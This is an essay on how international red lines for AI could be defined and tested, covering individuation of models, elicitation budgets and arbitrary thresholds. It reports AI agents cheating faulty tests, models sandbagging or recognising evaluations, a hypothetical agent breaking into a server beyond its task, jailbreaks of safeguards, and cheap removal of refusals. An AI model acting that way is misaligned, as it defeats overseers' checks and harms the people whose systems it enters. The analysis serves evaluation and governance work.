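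The acceptable probability also has to fall as the harm grows. A 3 percent chance of a local poisoning might lead a regulator to demand better safeguards, but the same chance of a pandemic would be a reason to forbid release. For harm on that scale, the adjudicator would in practice rule on what the system did in tests, because it would be irresponsible to wait for people to die.

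## What the line attaches to: weights, systems, running copies or people

An adjudicator ruling on what an AI system did must first decide what counts as the system. Suppose a delivery company in Nairobi rents a model from a developer in California and runs 2,000 instances of it as purchasing agents. One instance can't get an order through, so it guesses the password to a supplier's server and enters the order itself. The other 1,999 instances do nothing unusual.

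If a red line prohibits weights that can break into computers, the developer crossed it months earlier, when it finished training the model, and all its other customers are using a prohibited model too. If the line prohibits deployed systems from breaking in, the company's purchasing system crossed it on Tuesday, but a homework assistant built on the same weights did not. If the line applies to running copies, one copy crossed it and may have shut down before anyone noticed. If the line prohibits people from using AI to break into computers, perhaps nobody crossed it, because nobody asked for a break-in.

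*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, calls this the individuation problem. It notes that California's SB 53 covers models that evade human control, but that the law doesn't specify how to attribute the evasion when a system has millions of instances, starts other agents or shares its weights with other products.

| Object | What an inspector can examine | What counts as a repeat | Possible remedies |
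|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file, and how it performs in tests | The same file, or one derived from it, shows the ability again | Retraining the model, or locking away or deleting the file |
| Deployed system | Safeguards, tools, access rules and usage logs | The same product does it again after a fix | A new safeguard, fewer tools, fewer users, or suspension |
| Instance | Its log and memory, if somebody kept them | Usually nothing, since most instances end with their task | Stopping it and saving its records |
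| Responsible actor | Contracts, instructions, test reports and witnesses | The same person or company does it again with any model | Fines, loss of a licence, or prosecution |

Instances seem a poor object for a rule because of repeat offences. A second after the Nairobi instance stops, the company can start another with the same weights and instructions, and it would be absurd to treat that one as a first offender. Punishing an instance also teaches it nothing unless somebody retrains the model or changes its instructions. Weights have a milder version of the problem, because changing a single number produces a technically different file. A rule on weights therefore has to cover files derived from the original.

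### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. A red line that applies to weights has to treat the two alike, but one that applies to deployed systems could permit Fable and prohibit Mythos, or permit both because Anthropic vets the users of Mythos.

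In June 2026, three days after the release of an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same.

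The order mixed up weights, systems and people. It covered two products with the same weights, the reported fault was in the safeguards of only one of them, and the restriction applied to people according to their nationality. Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. A classifier doesn't change the weights, so this fixed nothing if the danger was there. If the danger was in Fable's safeguards, there was little reason to suspend Mythos, which had fewer safeguards by design.

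Mythos also came back first. The government approved access to it for a set of American organisations on 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce. The order of their return makes most sense if officials were by then judging deployed systems, including who could use them. But most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the fault as minor.

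A deployed system can also contain more than one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards under which Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the queries that Fable 5 blocks. If a Fable user received a prohibited answer, an adjudicator would need the logs to tell which weights produced it.

### Matching each kind of line to an object

Each kind of red line seems to suit a different object. Lines on capability fit weights, because anyone who copies the weights also gets the model's abilities. A thief who copied the Mythos weights would get the model's hacking skills without Anthropic's access rules. Lines on behaviour fit deployed systems and running copies, because the same weights behave differently with different instructions and tools, and a log can show what a particular copy did. Lines on use fit people and companies, because they can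 choose to comply and courts can punish them if they don't.

This is a sensible default, and it works well for Fable and Mythos. The same capability line would cover both and might require strong security for the weights, while each product's behaviour would be judged separately.

However, an ability doesn't always depend on the weights alone. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. The same weights might fail a hacking test with an hour of computing time and pass with a week, or pass only with a scaffold that lets the model run programs. A capability line on weights therefore has to specify the tools and computing budget that go with them.

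### When a stranger retrains the model

The pairing works less well for open-weight models, because people with no connection to the developer can change them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 retraining versions of Meta's Llama 2-Chat on a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the largest version refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests.

Under a behaviour line, Meta's release could have been acceptable while the retrained version crossed the line, with Lermen's team responsible. Removing refusals mostly reveals what a model could already do, so under a capability line, if the retrained model was dangerous enough to cross, Meta's original file had probably crossed too. If whoever retrained the model had instead added an ability, for instance by training it on private laboratory notes about viruses, Meta's file would have been permitted under either line.

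People often retrain a model by producing an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users load on top of the original weights, and they may publish only that file. The adapter does nothing by itself and the original model passes its tests, so testing each file separately would miss a breach that occurs only when they are combined. The rule should cover any combination of files that somebody runs, or distributes for use together.

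Holding a developer responsible for everything that strangers might do with its model would be unfair, but the developer can foresee cheap and obvious changes. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model stayed below the company's own threshold for high capability. A treaty could require such a test, with a fixed budget. The developer would be responsible if the model crossed the line within that budget, and whoever retrained the model would be responsible if crossing the line took more. The test has to happen before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

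### "Model" and "system" in two legal texts

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and become part of many systems. According to one of the Act's recitals, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

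The EU AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring apply to systems, while its duties to assess severe risks and protect against theft apply to the most capable models. These are roughly the natural targets for each kind of rule. The Act has no term for a single running copy of a model.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which is linked to the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines AI broadly, as "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition" or other abilities such as planning and learning, and does not define "model" or "system" separately. Apart from a general ban on superintelligence, its main duties concern training runs, chips and research. These are easier to inspect than behaviour, since large collections of chips occupy buildings that inspectors can visit. Because the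 duties concern these objects, the remedies do too, and the treaty's agency could pause a training run, demand more monitoring or make a state give up hardware.

If an existing model broke into a hospital's computers, it would probably violate none of those duties. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, so this is more a limit of scope than a mistake. But some omitted cases matter for superintelligence too. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so it would seem to exclude a much better scaffold as well.

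Neither the European Commission's guidelines nor the draft treaty deals well with a stranger who spends $200 retraining a model. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if, as a rough test, the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The draft treaty exempts training runs below 10^22 operations from oversight. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, retraining a model with 70 billion parameters on ten million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, less than a two-thousandth of that limit.

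### When the behaviour appears only in a group

Testing a model in isolation can give a badly misleading result. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could never pass, and were told not to bypass tests. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer that would pass it.

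When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

A regulator who tested single agents and tolerated cheating in up to 10 percent of cases would have approved this model. A rule on running copies would detect breaches better, since each cheating agent disobeyed its own instructions. But stopping those agents would achieve little if their replacements read the same record.

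The line here is best attached to the deployed system, which includes the shared record and the automatic check that accepted the cheats. Changes to either can have a large effect. After Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Even working alone, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

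The other objects still matter when choosing a remedy. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so switching models might have solved the problem. Restarting the agents also helped. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with the first one's notes. The rate was 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. Vaid tested only programming tasks, mostly with a single model, so the exact rates may not carry over to conduct that a treaty would prohibit.

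It is harder to decide what a red line should attach to when no single agent does anything wrong. One agent could map a hospital's network for an inventory, another collect passwords for a security review, and a third check which passwords still work. Together they have broken into the network, although each did an ordinary office task. If one company runs all three, its deployed system crossed the line, but if three companies run them and the agents meet on an online marketplace, no deployed system contains the whole group. A treaty could make the marketplace responsible for monitoring such combinations, but this would miss agents that message each other directly.

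Groups of agents also make crossings hard to count. The OpenAI incident that the sponsors of the American superintelligence bill cite could count as one crossing or as more than 1,000, one for each agent. It would be better to count one crossing for each system and cause, and let the number of agents affect how serious it is. Otherwise the penalty would depend on how the developer happened to divide up the work.

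### Who has to fix it

The Nairobi break-in shows why a treaty needs a behaviour line as well as a use line. A use line, which restricts what people do with AI, doesn't cover the break-in because nobody chose it. A behaviour line, which restricts what systems do, covers it, but an adjudicator can't fine software. The treaty therefore has to specify both what must not happen and who must put it right. Whether Kenya or the United States is also in breach depends on what each promised to prevent.

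In this case the instance's log would show that the trigger occurred, and the delivery company would have to suspend or repair its purchasing system. If the same weights had produced break-ins for other customers, the developer would have to act too. The record of crossings should stay attached to both the company and the weights, so that renaming a product or restarting an agent doesn't clear it.

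The two companies would probably blame each other. The developer could argue that the customer gave its agent too much freedom, and the customer could reply that it could not examine the weights. An adjudicator could test both claims by running the same weights in a more restricted system and a different model in the customer's system. This would require the developer to keep old versions of its weights, and the customer to keep its old instructions and settings, long enough for someone to reproduce the incident.

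## Capability triggers depend on how hard evaluators try

Evaluators can find out whether a model has crossed a capability line only by trying to make it do what the line prohibits. The result depends on elicitation, which is their work on the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training. The dispute over the Fudan self-replication experiments was partly about differences in elicitation.

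"The model can do X" is therefore an incomplete claim. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that, without a description of the elicitation, it applies only to one test configuration. They audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether that feature was on. An adjudicator who relied on this literature would often not know what the researchers had tried.

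### A threshold needs a budget

For a given model and task, let S(m) be the share of attempts that succeed when evaluators use method m. The model's measured capability at budget B is then

C(B) = the maximum of S(m) over all methods m that cost no more than B.

The budget B limits money, working time, the tools the model may use, and extra training, and a method must stay within all of these limits. C(B) never falls as B grows, because a larger budget still allows every method that a smaller one does. Evaluators try only some of the possible methods, so the true C(B) may be higher than the value they report.

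A trigger has the form C(B) ≥ T, where C(B) is the capability evaluators can draw out of a model with budget B, and T is a threshold such as a 20 percent success rate. If a treaty sets T but not B, the trigger has no fixed meaning. Hardly any model can do anything dangerous when the budget is close to zero, but every model would cross the line with an unlimited budget, because evaluators could keep training the weights until they had in effect built a stronger model.

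Company thresholds can have this gap. OpenAI places a model at its critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The wording rules out human help but sets no limit on money, computing time or attempts.

Suppose a treaty restricts any model that can break into a standard test network in at least 20 percent of attempts, and two national institutes test the same weights.

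| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Time | One week | Three months |
| Tools | A standard scaffold | A scaffold built for this model, with professional hacking tools |
| Extra training | None | 500 solved practice problems |
| Successful attempts | 1 of 20 | 68 of 200 |
| Success rate | 5 percent | 34 percent |
| Result | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

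The treaty doesn't specify whose budget counts, so the developer's government will cite A and its rivals will cite B, even though neither institute has made a mistake.

The number of attempts also matters. If the true success rate with A's method is 5 percent, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^20). At $200 per attempt, the 20 attempts cost $4,000. The model is below a threshold of 20 percent per attempt, but far above a threshold of 20 percent per $4,000 campaign. Because an attacker only needs to get in once, the campaign is the better unit unless a failed attempt alerts the victim.

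A gap as wide as the one between A and B is plausible because small shortfalls compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if a test falls short of the best set-up in nine ways, and each shortfall alone would leave the model with 95 percent of its performance, 63 percent remains. If each would leave 90 percent, 39 percent remains. The calculation assumes that the shortfalls are independent, and they acknowledge that real ones are not.

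Older estimates, for models now long out of date, also showed large effects. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts and tools, and estimated that most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks.

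### What the Zero Energy result supports

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the UK institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for models to find, but nobody deliberately planted one in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

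Even here, the budget could have changed the result. If the institute had stopped every run at $300 and the models had worked in the same way, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have succeeded, but fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's. Only GPT-6.2 Astra would then have met a 50 percent threshold, although both models succeeded in every completed run without that limit.

The AI Security Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the result describes what a thief could do with stolen weights. The institute cautions in the abstract that the result does not reflect public deployment with safeguards on. Disabling safeguards is appropriate for testing a red line on what a model is capable of, but not one on what the public product does.

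According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network also had no security team watching it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give alert staff time to notice an intruder and lock it out. Its success rate against a defended network would probably be lower, but the test can't show by how much. The result applies better to companies with no security staff on duty overnight.

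A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The 12 successes therefore show how often GPT-6.2 Astra can break in once it has that access, which an outside attacker would have to obtain first. If an attacker obtained it half the time, the overall success rate would be about 50 percent. The institute could measure the actual rate by correcting the error and repeating the test, which would cost a few hundred dollars per run.

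GPT-6 Astra's perfect score covers only completed runs. Evaluators can fairly exclude a run that stopped because a server crashed, but a run that used up its budget is a failure at that budget. A treaty would need to specify which unfinished runs count toward the score.

These conditions mostly make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. However, the models solved the range the first time the institute tried, so a team that spent months on elicitation could probably have got in faster and more cheaply. The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise a hardened but unwatched network from a favourable starting point, typically for less than $200, but much weaker evidence that it could break into a staffed company from outside. Testing that directly would mean attacking a real company, and Uuk and colleagues warn that for the most dangerous properties,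 responsible research may never closely match real conditions.

### When the tasks run out

METR uses a more general measure of ability, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

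METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much elicitation goes into measuring a time horizon. Evaluators first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, within limits on time and tokens. Afterwards they check whether the token limit was too tight, and people review suspicious successes in case the model cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

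Measurement gets less precise once models can do nearly all the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Longer tasks help, but timing two experts on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

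The estimates also depend on statistical choices. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, some recent horizons fell by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about human completion times hardly changed the speed of progress, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applied to a reading of 27 hours, the correct figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Whether a model crossed a treaty threshold of 24 hours would then depend on the analysis as much as on the model.

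In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A threshold ten times higher therefore doesn't always allow the same amount of further progress, though negotiators might assume it does.

The kind of task also matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and everyday work is messier than a self-contained test. But two evaluators could both report a horizon in hours while measuring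 very different things.

A red line on automating AI research would be even harder to measure, because much research has no answer that a program can check. In one of METR's newer tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Other judges might have been more generous, so a treaty that used such a task would have to specify the judges.

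### Models that notice the test

A score also underestimates a model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, as some models have done in experiments. A model that can recognise a test could sandbag only during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

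A model can recognise a test without underperforming in it. A model that identifies nearly every task as a possible test may even behave much the same in all of them. But evaluators can no longer assume that a model behaves in their test as it does in ordinary work.

Evaluators can look for signs of underperformance in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. These methods work only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing and the developer answers honestly.

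Retraining depends less on trust. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Retraining them on a few good answers often restored the hidden ability without the password. The method is less useful for tasks where nobody can supply good answers, including any that people can't yet do. The researchers had also deliberately trained the models to hide the ability, and a model that hid one without being trained to might resist retraining more.

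### Ten failures prove little

Even a model performing at full capability can fail several times in a row by chance. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 percent, since any higher p would make the failures even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3.

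After ten clean trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 30 percent, and the exact bound is 26 percent. A model that breaks into one network in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten trials and looking harmless. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials. At $168 each, those trials would cost about $50,000, and probably more, because a failing run often continues until it reaches its limit.

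Ten attempts is a realistic number for an expensive test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier UK range in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for its predecessor. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals for these success rates are 26 to 88 percent and 7 to 65 percent. These overlap too much for the runs alone to establish that the newer version was better. If a treaty set its threshold at a 50 percent success rate, evaluators could not confidently place either version above or below it.

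More trials don't make up for poor elicitation. If the scaffold has a broken tool, 300 attempts may all fail for the same reason. The bound applies to S(m), the success rate of the evaluators' method, and not to C(B), the best rate available within the budget. Successes are more informative because a better method could only raise the rate. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true rate of at least 78 percent under the test conditions.

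### What a treaty could fix

The clause below turns these points into a testing rule. An annex would list the task and budget for each capability.

1. A model has a listed capability if any method within the listed budget lets it complete the listed task in at least 10 percent of attempts.
2. The budget limits money, working time, tools and extra training, and matches what a realistic attacker could use. For conduct that needs no attacker, such as self-replication, it matches the largest resources that the developer or its customers give the system.
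3. Evaluators switch off the safeguards, exclude successes achieved by cheating, and record any defenders and starting access.
4. Evaluators may find that a model lacks the capability only if they have used the full budget, had the right to retrain the weights, and shown with 95 percent confidence that the success rate of their best method is below 10 percent.
5. A finding that a model has the capability needs no minimum spending, but a second team must be able to repeat it.

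Paragraphs 4 and 5 treat the two findings differently because a success on a small budget still counts, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluators stopped too early. Paragraph 4 requires about 30 attempts if none succeeds. A model that succeeds twice in 30 attempts fits neither finding, so the evaluators would have to continue testing. How sure an adjudicator must be before declaring a breach is a separate question.

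OpenAI has used a stricter trigger, saying of Astra, then an upcoming model, that it could not rule out the critical level. This approach puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, but no number of trials without a success can bring the upper bound on a model's success rate to zero. A treaty that adopted it would need to specify the success rate that evaluators must rule out, as paragraph 4 does.

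It is easier for a company to promise that its evaluators will try as hard as a realistic attacker than to specify how hard that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework under which elicitation resources should match those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave it a fairly high mark but asked what resources the company had in mind. A criminal gang might spend $100,000 on attacking a bank, while an intelligence service could spend $50 million. The annex would have to choose between these budgets for each red line, and testing on the gang's budget would miss abilities that only the intelligence service could draw out.

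Developers will object most to the right to retrain, because it gives outsiders access to their most valuable files, the model weights. Inspectors could retrain the model on the developer's own computers, so that the weights don't have to leave. The annex should publish the budgets and tasks, but not the most effective techniques. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that techniques for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

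A more basic objection is that any protocol will soon be out of date. The UK institute spent five months on Zero Energy, and its chief executive admitted that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Paragraph 1 partly addresses this by fixing the budget instead of the method, so a better scaffold counts as soon as someone can use it within the budget. A solved test can also still serve as a trigger, just as bathroom scales that stop at 150 kilograms can show whether someone exceeds a limit of 100, though they can't rank people above 150. But states will often want thresholds near the abilities of the strongest models, where tests are scarcest and least precise.

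If the budget is fixed, a model can cross the line without changing, because evaluators can get more out of the same weights for $100,000 as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. A treaty could require a new test every six months and count a crossing only from the date of the test. After a crossing, the developer could restrict a model on its own servers, but it could not recall open weights.

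Governments have already tested models together. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, announced its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 2025 exercise tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, and focused on methodological problems rather than on rating the models. These exercises are a useful but limited precedent for a shared protocol. China was not a founding member of the network, and no threshold or penalty depended on the results, so nobody had a reason to dispute them.

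A treaty body could also test the evaluators. It could give each institute a model with an ability hidden behind a password, as in the 2024 experiment, and see which ones found the ability within the budget. The OPCW does something similar with chemical laboratories, which must identify the substances in test samples to keep their designation. An institute that missed the hidden ability would lose the right to certify models as below the threshold until it passed another test.

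## Gradual growth and the charge that any threshold is arbitrary

Even a careful testing rule contains a number, such as a 10 percent success rate, and a developer whose model scores 11 percent can fairly ask what is so different about 9. Critics of red lines can turn this complaint into a general argument:

1. AI ability grows in small steps.
2. No single small step turns a tolerable system into an intolerable one.
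3. A line is justified only if the systems just above it differ in some important way from those just below it.
4. Therefore no line is justified.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. If both statements are true, a million grains are not a heap either. The same reasoning would imply that if an early chatbot was tolerable, every later system is too, however powerful, which few critics of thresholds believe.

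Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the reasoning. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that some exact number of grains makes a heap, although nobody can know which. Others hold that there is no fact about whether some piles are heaps. On both views, heaps exist and a million grains can make one. Critics of red lines therefore have a better case if they accept that some systems would be intolerable and claim only that every exact boundary is arbitrary.

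### How small are the steps?

AI ability grows only partly in small steps, because companies release models at intervals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, and a threshold of either a 10 or a 90 percent success rate would have separated it from GPT-6 Astra. But drafters can't rely on these gaps, because a developer can save many intermediate versions during training and release one that falls just short of a limit.

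Some small steps probably also matter a lot. Suppose a break-in takes 50 actions in a row. An agent that gets each action right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 0.5 percent of attempts, while one that gets each right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 61 percent. Self-replication has a true tipping point. If each copy makes an average of 0.95 further copies before somebody removes it, the outbreak dies out, but at 1.05 it can keep growing until it runs out of computers.

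Self-improvement may have a tipping point too. Suppose an AI system makes an improvement of size g, which enables another r times as large, and so on. If r is below 1, the improvements add up to g/(1 − r), which is 2g when r is 0.5 and 10g when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Nobody knows the value of r, and in practice it would probably change as researchers used up the easy gains. One step could therefore matter enormously without anyone being able to identify it in advance.

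Small risks also add up without any tipping point. If each of 100 steps carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 10 percent, and someone who approved each step because its risk was small might never have approved the total risk.

### Speed limits and meeting points

The weakest part of the argument is its demand for an important difference between cases just above and just below the line. Most laws that contain numbers would fail that test. Towns set speed limits of 50 kilometres an hour, though nobody thinks a car becomes dangerous at 51, because drivers need to know what others expect of them and police need something to measure.

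The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can coordinate on a point that has no special merit. When he asked people where they would meet somebody in New York without having agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too. Companies or states that would stop if their rivals stopped need a similar point, and a round number that everyone already knows can serve as one.

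This reply justifies having a line and keeping to it, but it can't establish where the line should be. A speed limit of 300 kilometres an hour would coordinate a town's drivers as well as a safe one would. Evidence about danger has to determine the reasonable range, and the choice of a number within it can then be a matter of convention.

Schelling also observed that differences in kind make better stopping points than differences in degree. "No poison gas" is easier to uphold than "a little poison gas". For AI research, the natural line of this type would be no help from AI at all, and companies crossed it years ago. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes another candidate, a ban on systems updating their own weights in real time, which experts discussed at the Athens Roundtable on AI and law in December 2025. An inspector could apply such a rule fairly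 easily, but it would not cover a model that designs its successor while its own weights stay fixed.

### When does AI start improving itself?

The critics' argument fits self-improvement better than any other red line. Participants in the London discussion said that self-improvement had already begun, since developers use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, and that this makes any limit politically and technically contentious. That was an opinion voiced at a meeting of 76 experts, but Anthropic's figures support it. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. In a standard exercise in speeding up a small AI model's training, Claude's average result rose from about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

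People still choose most of the research questions, though their advantage is shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked several models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent. None of these figures gives a date when self-improvement started.

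Two companies nevertheless wrote thresholds for it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches that level if it causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A generation might then take four weeks instead of 20. OpenAI would halt further development at this level, as it would at the critical level for hacking.

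A model met Anthropic's former AI R&D-5 threshold if it could cause two years' worth of growth in effective training compute in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic put the average pace at roughly 35-fold a year, so two years' worth is 35², or about 1,000-fold. A threshold of five years' worth in one year would be far more permissive, since it would require growth of 35⁵, or about 50 million-fold.

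The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's line would let about three years of progress accumulate before it triggered. It adds that OpenAI never defined "several months" or a generational improvement, and used no outside evaluators for self-improvement in its report on GPT-5.5. The missing definitions matter because, at five times the 2024 pace, three months produce 15 months' worth of progress and nine months produce 45.

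OpenAI also did not specify how to measure progress, which matters even more. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since February 2026 OpenAI's models had been getting better at predicting text about seven times as fast as in 2022 to 2025. METR's time horizons used to double about every seven months, but in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, about twice as fast. By the first measure, progress has been faster than OpenAI's limit for most of a year, though against a slightly different baseline. By the second, it is close to Anthropic's old limit and well short of OpenAI's. Neither measure shows how much of the speed-up AI caused, which both companies' definitions require.

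The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic no longer uses its AI R&D-5 threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described its framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Drafters could repair OpenAI's definition by naming the measure, the baseline and the number of months. They should probably also drop the requirement that AI caused the speed-up, because an adjudicator could hardly separate the contributions of people, chips and models, and overseers who can't keep up face the same problem whatever the cause. But the rule would then limit the speed of progress itself, and it could stop a company whose speed-up came from its human researchers.

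### What researchers think of such lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good response. A forecaster at a non-profit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. OpenAI's phrase "superhuman research scientist" is close to the danger, but it is nearly impossible to judge whether a model fits it. A test score would be easy to judge, but a model that can't do research might still score high.

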